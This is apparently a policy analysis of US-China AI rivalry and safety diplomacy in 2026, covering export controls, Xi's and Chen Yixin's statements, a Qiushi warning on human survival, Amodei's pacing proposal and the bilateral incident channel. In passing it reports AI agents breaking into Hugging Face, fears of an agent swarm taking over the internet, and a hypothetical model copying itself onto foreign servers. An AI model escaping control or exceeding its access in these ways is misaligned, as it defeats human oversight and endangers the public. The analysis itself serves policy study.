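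Mirror-imaging, where analysts assume that the other side thinks as they do, is the hardest mistake to notice. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the Commission recommended such a project for the United States without showing that China had one. Some safety advocates made a similar mistake in 2023, when they supposed that China was at the stage of AI safety awareness that America had reached a decade earlier. They assumed that concern would grow in China as it had in America, through independent researchers and public argument, although China restricts both.

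### From a reading to a policy

American controls on chip exports are the clearest case of a view of China becoming policy. Liu's account begins in 2017, when the State Council's AI plan alarmed defence and technology circles in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. A different commission later proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

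A few people carried these ideas into government. Liu, citing a *Wired* investigation, traces the key work on the controls to officials who had overlapped at the think tank CSET and the White House science office. Jason Matheny had worked at Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan became technology advisers in Biden's White House. The controls came out in October 2022, before Aschenbrenner's essay and the 2024 recommendation, so neither can have caused them.

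Before ChatGPT, the US government's public case for restricting chips was mainly about Chinese military uses. After ChatGPT appeared, another argument gained influence among Biden's advisers. They came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first could keep a lasting advantage, so they saw restricting chips as a way to stop China from getting there first. In January 2025 Axios reported, after private interviews with senior Biden officials, that they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

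Liu's account of who influenced whom is persuasive, partly because it includes Open Philanthropy, now Transformer's main funder, among the organisations that shaped the policy. But it can't show that the controls depended on these people, since an administration that had never heard of AGI might have restricted the same chips because of the PLA.

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but drew different conclusions. Its White House advisers doubted that AGI was close, and Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to China could count as a way to win under that definition, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. Officials who believe China is racing can therefore favor different policies, depending on what they think the race is for.

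The Commission's proposal had less direct effect. Its members were still promoting it to lawmakers and officials in February 2025, while Congress was busy with the budget. Trump's AI Action Plan that July adopted the goal of winning the AI race, but relied on deregulation, faster construction and exports instead of a single government programme.

Race rhetoric did not prevent diplomacy. In spring 2026 Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Within about a week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

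## What Xi, the state security minister and the Party's journal said of AI risk in 2026

Three Chinese texts from 2026 gave foreign analysts new evidence about Beijing's intentions. Xi spoke about AI at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September, and the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ran an article on the global governance of AI on 16 November. All three describe AI as dangerous, but Xi, Chen and the journal's writer worried about different dangers, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

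### A horse that runs fast and steadily

Xi attended the opening of Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS (2026). His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), contains four proposals. The first is open, innovation-driven development, and the second concerns risk. The last two are respect for different cultures and better global governance.

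Xi said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. The Chinese adjectives, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, are closer to "intrinsic" and "derivative". Intrinsic risks arise inside the technology, as when a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, while derivative risks follow from its effects on the world, such as lost jobs. Xi gave no examples, but TC260's risk frameworks make a similar distinction.

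In Shanghai, Xi recommended that every country set up a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had asked for much the same for China at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. Such a system could limit the damage from a dangerous model, but it would not stop a company from training one.

Xi also wanted AI to stay "always under human control", a phrase Chinese officials had used for years. Near the end, in the official English version, he said countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing so quickly. He takes that speed as given, and the Chinese version ties the measures to it more closely: the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve them.

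The official English also makes Xi sound a little more cautious than the Chinese does. In the English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", whereas in the Chinese, Xi said China gives development and *anquan* equal weight. The same sentence compares AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. Xi wants the horse to run both fast and steadily.

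Immediately after the line on human control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but American export controls are the obvious target. His words could complicate a slowdown agreement, because Washington would probably justify limits on Chinese training runs, or inspections of Chinese data centres, on national security grounds, and Chinese diplomats could then quote Xi in opposing these measures.

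Two days after the speech, the state news agency published *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Xinhua, 2026), which explained Xi's passage on risk. The article says that keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable does not mean putting shackles on its development, and that "fast" and "steady" support each other. Official commentary rarely addresses speed so directly. The article appeared in July, before any American developer had asked China to join a slowdown, so Xinhua's reporters were not defending a negotiating position.

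### An organisation for countries that want to catch up

Xi used the speech to celebrate the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed up on the eve of the conference, by PTS's count. The Xinhua commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) called WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and said its purpose was to help countries of the Global South develop AI faster, use and govern it better, and narrow the gap with richer countries.

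Chen Zhimin, a scholar at Fudan University, gave a fuller account in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (*People's Daily*, 2026). WAICO is open to every state and is supposed to supplement the United Nations, not replace it. It would turn occasional conferences into permanent cooperation on development strategies, governance rules, technical standards, training and joint research. Neither writer mentions inspecting laboratories or limiting what they train.

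The practical offers in Xi's speech were also about spreading AI. Over five years China will provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, build centres for AI applications with six groups of countries, including ASEAN and the African Union, and help 30 countries adopt an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

WAICO would therefore be an awkward place to negotiate a slowdown. Its members joined to get more AI, and few have a developer near the frontier. A limit on the most capable models would depend above all on the United States and China. WAICO could still be useful for narrower work, such as agreeing on common safety tests, if its members provide the engineers.

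### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, and he signed it as both minister and Party secretary of the MSS. Caixin's summary links it to the part of the new Five-Year Plan on modernising national security. Chen commits to faster AI progress before he discusses the dangers. He begins with Xi's instructions on AI, which in Cowhig's translation include using the state's power to mobilise national resources and promoting a "systemic leap" in China's AI capabilities.

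Chen offers one set of remedies for all six risks, so readers must partly infer which remedy addresses which risk. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, research on chips and software, and faster legislation.

Political security comes first among the six risks. By June 2026, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, according to the Chinese text of the six risks on the financial site 金融界. Chen fears that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes, generated articles and automated commenters to spread political rumours cheaply and provoke conflict. Monitoring and security reviews would give the state more control over such material. These measures don't require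 cutting back on AI, and the state's AI Plus programme is bringing AI to the people Chen worries about.

Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase of cyber attack, in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale, links them into a route through a network and carries out the attack, while another AI defends. Martin notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China and didn't mention China's own hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

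American and Chinese developers could reduce this danger by both ceasing to make models better at hacking. Defenders would have time to fix the flaws that existing models can find, and attackers would gradually run out of easy targets. Chen instead wants better monitoring and more Chinese research on the underlying technology, which means tighter control and faster development.

Chen also writes that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and sort Chinese data, and that careless users give sensitive material to foreign AI products. He criticises open-source agents such as "Lobster", which became very popular in the first half of 2026, saying that an outsider could take remote control of the user's device. The natural remedy is stricter control over which AI products people use. This would not slow the development of better ones, and if it kept foreign products out, Chinese companies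 would gain customers.

The next risk Chen describes is technological monopoly, which is a reason to move faster. He accuses unnamed countries of using their advantages in AI theory, model design and computing power to hold others back. He lists trade blacklists, export controls, domination of technical standards and closed-source software, although he has just warned about an open-source tool. He wants China to do more of its own research on chips and basic software. A slowdown that limited only the rate of improvement would make this problem worse, because it would preserve the advantage he complains about.

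Chen treats the pace of AI as a problem in itself only when he discusses social governance. He writes that AI has developed so quickly that laws, ethical principles and institutions often lag behind, and that it is hard to say who is responsible when an automated decision goes wrong. He favors writing laws faster rather than slowing AI down. According to China Daily's summary, these laws would cover research and development as well as use, so depending on the drafting, they might reach the unreleased models that the current rules exempt.

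Chen ends with warfare, writing that whoever uses algorithms to sense more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the American and Israeli war with Iran, where AI helped combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. An official who believes this will want better military AI quickly. Chen's list doesn't include the unreliable data, fragile networks and misleading advice that PLA writers had described in their own journals.

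Chen thus seeks more control, more speed or both, depending on the risk, and never asks developers to build less capable models. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that his essay doesn't mention human extinction. His six risks don't include loss of control either, although TC260 featured it prominently in the framework it released the next day.

The essay is better evidence of what worried the MSS before anyone asked China to slow down than of China's considered response to the American proposals. Those proposals were only days old when the essay came out, and a minister's article for an official magazine probably takes longer than that to write and approve.

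The essay is also in some tension with Xi's complaint in July about overstretching national security, since Chen extends the concept to rumours, chatbots, software licences and biased algorithms. Xi was objecting to what other countries do in the name of security, and nothing suggests that he meant to restrain his own ministry. But American negotiators could fairly point out that both governments use the concept very broadly.

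### One sentence in *Qiushi*

The *Qiushi* article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, is about the practical problems of governing AI globally. Much of it is conventional. Qing Yuan writes that a few developed countries have 87 percent of the world's large models, that governments can take years to agree on one technical standard, and that export controls have damaged trust between major powers.

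In a paragraph on risks that cross borders, Qing Yuan describes deepfakes of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. The last sentence of the paragraph attracted attention abroad. In it, Qing Yuan turns to what is "more alarming", writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

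The disputed phrase is *zhineng baofa*. In English, "intelligence explosion" refers specifically to an AI improving itself, with each version better at making improvements than the last, until its abilities far exceed those of people. *Baofa* can mean an eruption or an outbreak, and jacquesthibs says some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst". Qing Yuan might therefore mean only the current rush of new and better models.

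The surrounding text favours the stronger meaning. Two paragraphs into the diagnosis, Qing Yuan has already called AI a technology that can iterate on its own and said that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution that traditional tests can't predict. That is close to the English idea, though Qing Yuan never defines the phrase or explains how self-improvement would produce bad goals. The choice between "explosion" and "burst" also matters less than the dispute suggests, because with either word the sentence still describes an AI with unintended goals and a threat to human survival.

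### How much authority the article has

Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports. *Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal, and officials across the country read it for guidance. Chinese experts had already said similar things elsewhere. At a forum in Beijing on 4 July, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in the city, said there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction, according to *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026).

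On a more sceptical reading, the article expresses the journal's view and doesn't signal a change of policy. Qing Yuan looks like a pen name, which Party publications often use for articles by their own writers. If so, no minister has signed the warning and ministries don't have to defend it.

Comparing the text with Xi's speech further supports the sceptics. In the part on remedies, Qing Yuan copies Xi's sentences on monitoring, human control and national security almost word for word, but the speech contains nothing like the sentence about human survival. Party writers usually stay close to the leader's words when they can, so Qing Yuan was probably going beyond anything Xi had said in public.

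On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the article's diagnosis as a separate piece with the sentence unchanged, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as an unnoticed slip. But the repetition is not new evidence about the leadership, and the milder language remained in use. A *People's Daily* essay on AI safety, published on 1 December, opened with Xi's phrase "safe and controllable" and called this an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development.

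Sheehan's narrow claim seems right that the Party's main theory journal has now published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The warning makes the subject safer for other officials and scholars to raise, but it doesn't show that anyone with power over the laboratories plans to act on it.

### Starting with the weather

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the danger described. One is for countries to develop and share technical tools for finding flaws, detecting deepfakes and assessing risks, and to use AI to monitor AI. Risk control has lagged behind the technology, and the aim is to speed up governance so that it keeps pace with innovation, without making the technology wait.

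Another remedy is flexible regulation. Each country would choose its own model of governance and leave companies reasonable room to experiment, but nobody would be allowed to cross certain safety "red lines". Qing Yuan doesn't define these lines or say who would enforce them. The article also calls for providing poorer countries with computing power, training and simpler AI applications, and for long-term dialogue on subjects such as autonomous weapons and data protection.

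Finally, because geopolitical blocs are hostile and a full consensus is out of reach for now, Qing Yuan recommends that governments start with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday services. Success in these fields would build trust for harder ones.

Diplomats often start with easy subjects, and for most of the problems in the article this is sensible. For an intelligence explosion it looks far too slow. If AI might begin to improve itself beyond human control, governments could use up the available time on easier subjects such as flood warnings. Qing Yuan may think the danger is distant, or may have judged that nothing more ambitious was possible. The article came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so Qing Yuan may also have wanted to avoid anticipating what the two leaders would agree.

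### Where the texts differ

| | Xi, July | Chen, September | *Qiushi*, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Measures against it must keep improving | Not among the six risks | Signs of it already visible; could threaten human survival |
| Foreign threat | Countries that put their own security above that of others | Hostile propaganda, spies, American hacking models, export controls | Export controls and exclusive clubs that block cooperation |
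| Pace | Fast and steady | A leap in Chinese capabilities; laws must catch up | Risk control should keep up with innovation |
| Remedy | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Security reviews, a monitoring platform, Chinese technology, new laws | Shared safety tools, red lines, help for poorer countries, easy subjects first |

Chen is the only one of the three who runs a security agency, and he says the least about AI escaping control. The strongest warning comes from Qing Yuan, a writer who has no such position. The purposes of the texts explain part of this difference, so it doesn't by itself show that officials with real responsibilities disbelieve in the danger. Chen was writing about national security, so he looked for enemies. Qing Yuan was arguing for global governance and needed dangers that no country can handle alone, such as a runaway AI. Directly after the sentence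 on human survival, Qing Yuan says that no country can handle any of the risks in the paragraph alone.

Chen and Qing Yuan differ more sharply on military AI. Chen sees algorithms as a way to gain the initiative in war. Qing Yuan worries that automated command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly make a conflict worse. Both describe AI speeding up decisions, so an army that follows Chen's advice increases the danger Qing Yuan describes. Xi's speech doesn't discuss warfare.

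### From fear to a slowdown

The Chinese state may not agree to slow AI down even if it fears AI. To agree, officials would have to fear AI itself, not just AI in the hands of enemies. They would also have to believe that slower development reduces the danger better than tighter control does, and that the United States would slow down too.

Most of Chen's fears don't meet the first condition. He would presumably welcome delaying the next Claude Mythos, but delaying its Chinese equivalent would leave China with weaker defences. His reasoning therefore supports an American pause much better than a joint one. Loss of control is different because a Chinese model that escaped human control could be as dangerous to China as an American one. Of the three texts, only the *Qiushi* article develops this fear, though Xi's speech touches on it.

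The texts are evidence against the second condition. Xi, Chen and Qing Yuan all propose better monitoring and faster rules, and Xinhua's reporters denied that controllability means shackles. Qing Yuan also wants to use AI to monitor AI, which gives regulators their own reason to want more capable models.

Chinese developers openly discuss recursive self-improvement, which Qing Yuan warns could end badly. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". No published Chinese rule requires companies to report such work, though a government that had decided to act on the warning in *Qiushi* could start by requiring it.

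Qing Yuan says that trust between major powers keeps falling, and that this has delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. An official who took the threat to human survival entirely seriously might still refuse a slowdown for fear that American companies would continue in secret.

The texts don't mention a slowdown, and that omission deserves some weight, though less in some cases than in others. It means little in July or in Chen's essay, because the idea had barely reached Beijing. By mid-November governments and developers had argued about a slowdown for two months, and Qing Yuan still didn't mention it, even to set conditions. But a Party journal is an unlikely place to offer a concession before the leaders have negotiated one, and no Chinese writer could easily contradict Xi's wish for AI to run fast.

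Two of the proposals could still make a later slowdown easier. The AI research and development law that Chen wants could give regulators, for the first time, a legal right to see models that companies have not released. Qing Yuan's red lines could limit development if officials defined them by what a model can do, such as training its own successor without human help. Laboratories could carry on as before if the red lines covered only what a model may say or what criminals may do with it.

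## Beijing's answer to American calls for a slowdown, September to December 2026

The calls to slow AI that reached Beijing in autumn 2026 came from the heads of American companies, while the Trump administration opposed slowing down. Chinese officials were therefore answering people who could not sign an agreement between states, and the public record shows no offer from anyone who could.

### What Amodei asked for

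Anthropic had already discussed a pause earlier in 2026. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, the pause would be conditional on well-resourced laboratories in several countries, including both the United States and China, stopping together and on verification that they had stopped. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to pace the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, notes that the letter does not define the mechanism.

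On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies keep training models, but slowly enough to make each one safe. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

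The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
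3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

Most of these demands fall on American companies and on Washington. China enters only at the third step, as one of the "authoritarian" governments, and if the steps came in that order it would be joining rules that others had written. (Amodei did say that the order wasn't strict.)

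Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead gave Beijing better grounds for suspicion. The lead would survive a slowdown only if China slowed about as much or was held back by something else, such as a shortage of chips. Anthropic had argued in another 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official who read both texts could reasonably conclude that pacing was meant to preserve the current ranking.

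Finding evaluators acceptable to both governments would also be a problem. METR is American, and China's security ministry is unlikely to let foreigners have the same access to DeepSeek's training runs as an employee. Chinese evaluators might do the job instead, but Washington would then have to trust them.

The containment reading doesn't fit the whole plan, however. The first step bound only Anthropic. The second, taken alone, would slow China's competitors and leave Chinese companies unrestricted, so a purely self-interested government in Beijing should have welcomed it.

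Amodei also had American critics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei's essay asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than it demonstrated it. Bauschard also asked how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wanted.

### The reply of 14 September

The Chinese foreign ministry answered on the Monday. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told a regular briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo wanted all parties to promote the "open and inclusive" development of AI. By then Elon Musk and Sam Altman had said they agreed with Amodei.

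Rao reported this as a dismissal of the American calls, which is a fair reading of the tone. But in Xinhua's account, Guo neither said that China would refuse to slow down nor set conditions for doing so. Later accounts made the reply more specific. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as an attempt to preserve American technological supremacy. Xinhua's report contains no such accusation, though Guo may have made it elsewhere in the briefing. Guo was speaking on the first working day after the essay, when a spokesperson has usually had time only to agree on a line with colleagues, so it would be a mistake to treat these two sentences as a considered policy.

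The accusation would have matched what the Chinese press was already printing. Asia Times reported that in July, state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. People who expected tighter controls had little reason to take an American company's proposal at face value in September.

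Trump rejected the warnings on the same day as Guo did, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in talks with China, had just said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Even if a Chinese leader had wanted a joint slowdown, he would have had no partner for it in Washington that week.

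### One dialogue with two names

The two governments were already preparing to talk. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, argued on 3 September that the two countries should cooperate on safety in practical ways while they compete. The next day Laurie Chen (2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

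Those talks took place in New York, during the trade consultations before Xi's state visit. Bessent's counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The Americans proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

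Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The next exchange would take place by November, and the two countries would open a channel for reporting incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms all of this in nearly the same words, as the seventh of its eight items.

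The Chinese text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two governments set up talks specifically on the dangers of such an AI. The different names also show that Chinese drafters did not simply copy the American account, so the points on which the two texts agree carry more weight.

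Neither text mentions slowing anything down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the preparations for the next summit.

In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explains the principles Beijing attached to China's relationship with the United States. He defines "fairness" as, among other things, not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and "reciprocity" as each side addressing the other's concerns on an equal basis. Wang was talking about the whole relationship, not AI, but if applied to AI, these principles would rule out a slowdown designed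 to keep America ahead and would leave room for one that treated the two countries as equals.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Americans next expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models and to set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing pre-release tests would be useful because it could show each government what the other considers dangerous. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow development.

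A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent then travelled to Shenzhen for Trump's meeting with Xi, where the leaders discussed AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue met again by the end of November, because neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session or a list of attendees. Officials may have met in private, or the two governments may have counted the summit as the promised exchange.

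The list of participants would be informative. At the Geneva round of May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT took part in supporting roles. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing treated those talks as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as risk management.

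In 2026 both governments put economic officials in charge. Bessent and He can reach their leaders quickly, which the Geneva delegations probably couldn't do, but neither runs an organisation that tests models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

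If a Chinese company found one of its models copying itself onto servers abroad, the company would have to tell a ministry, the ministry would have to decide that the incident was serious enough, and someone senior would have to approve telling the Americans. Each would have a reason to wait, because an alert would reveal a failure and perhaps a capability that the other side didn't know about, and it might give Washington grounds for new restrictions. An agreed definition of an incident would help because officials could then report one as a matter of routine, but the two governments hadn't published a definition.

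### Shenzhen, 19 November

On 16 November, the day the *Qiushi* article on AI and human survival appeared, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump met Xi three days later, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

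At the summit Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and the two talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reports that Trump said the next day they had agreed to work out joint safety measures. This suggests that the leaders had not yet agreed on specific measures.

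Bessent gave a more definite account in a television interview on 20 November, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He ranked this among the main achievements of the trip, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account is less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI "always" under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", an American term that appears nowhere else in the report. The report doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

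| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Confirmed, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Confirmed |
| Guardrails | Trump: minimum guardrails, with joint measures to be worked out | Xi called for coordination on security risks |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent: agreed in Shenzhen | Only the general phrase about human control |
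| Slower development | Not part of the talks | Not mentioned |

Xinhua's omission of military decisions isn't a denial, since Chinese summaries of Xi's remarks have left out military matters before. A promise to keep people involved in those decisions is also consistent with what he said in public. But the only source for the promise is Bessent, an American official who is neither a soldier nor a diplomat. A short joint text would have settled the matter. The two governments published matching texts in September, so the lack of one in November suggests that they hadn't agreed on wording, or that Beijing preferred not to commit itself in writing.

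### What "involved" and "major" would mean

Bessent's description of the military understanding changed during the same interview. He began with "any military decisions", which would include an officer's choice of which sonar contact to follow. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. The last version is much narrower, because it might cover only the order to begin.

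He didn't define "major". An invasion of Taiwan would qualify under any definition, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would, or a drone that selects and destroys a single vehicle. Missile defences pose a different problem. A ship under attack may have only seconds to fire, so its crew may need to leave the system on automatic.

The word "involved" is even looser. It covers an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets with one click, and a brigade commander who accepts whatever the software recommends because headquarters expects it. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons at least concerned one identifiable decision.

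Neither government could easily check whether the other required human approval for strikes. An outside observer can see a strike but can't see who approved it, and a system that waits for human approval in peacetime could run without it after a change to its settings. It seems very unlikely that either armed force would open its command software to inspection, but the two could keep secure records of who authorised each attack, agree to show the relevant ones after an accident, and explain their procedures to each other.

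Some of this could go into the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September to conclude as soon as possible. If a Chinese drone attacked an American ship, the most urgent question would be whether anybody had ordered the attack, and the Americans might get an answer in time over a working telephone line. China did not say in its list of results that the memorandum will cover AI.

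The understanding is worth having because a war started by mistake would be a disaster for both countries. It also requires little sacrifice, because neither leader wants a machine to start one. We can infer very little from it about a slowdown. Bessent himself separated the two subjects, saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

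### Hong Kong, 2 December

Amodei and Altman each returned to the subject in an essay on 30 November. According to Faisal, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. He also proposed laws that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities and let an American safety body block unsafe jumps. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work too, at a "real competitive cost".

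OpenAI's proposal differs in design from Amodei's September plan. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Because these limits cap capability, Chinese laboratories that joined could catch up while the leaders waited.

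Chinese experts responded on 2 December at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The *South China Morning Post* reported their remarks the next day, and Faisal retells its report. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who once briefed Xi and now sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another".

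Gao would, however, restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives without human direction. This category could cover very little or a great deal, depending on how officials defined it. It might well include models that train their own successors, which are Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few company chiefs set the pace of AI development. He wanted evidence and market forces to decide it, and suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of room for innovation. The comparison favours speed less than he seems to have intended, because regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Those controls are close to the waiting period and blocking powers that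 Amodei had just proposed.

The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, because a government can't restrict dangerous systems alone unless it can recognise them beforehand. Otherwise, it must slow down a wider group of models or accept that it will sometimes act too late.

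Gao and Gong advise the state but don't speak for it, so their remarks are better evidence of the advice Beijing is getting than of what it has decided. The foreign ministry doesn't appear to have answered OpenAI's proposal in the days after it came out, so the Hong Kong panel is the closest thing to a Chinese reply.

### What Beijing refused

Chinese officials may have objected to slowing down at all, to slowing down on American terms, or to slowing down while China is behind. Each objection would require a different offer, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

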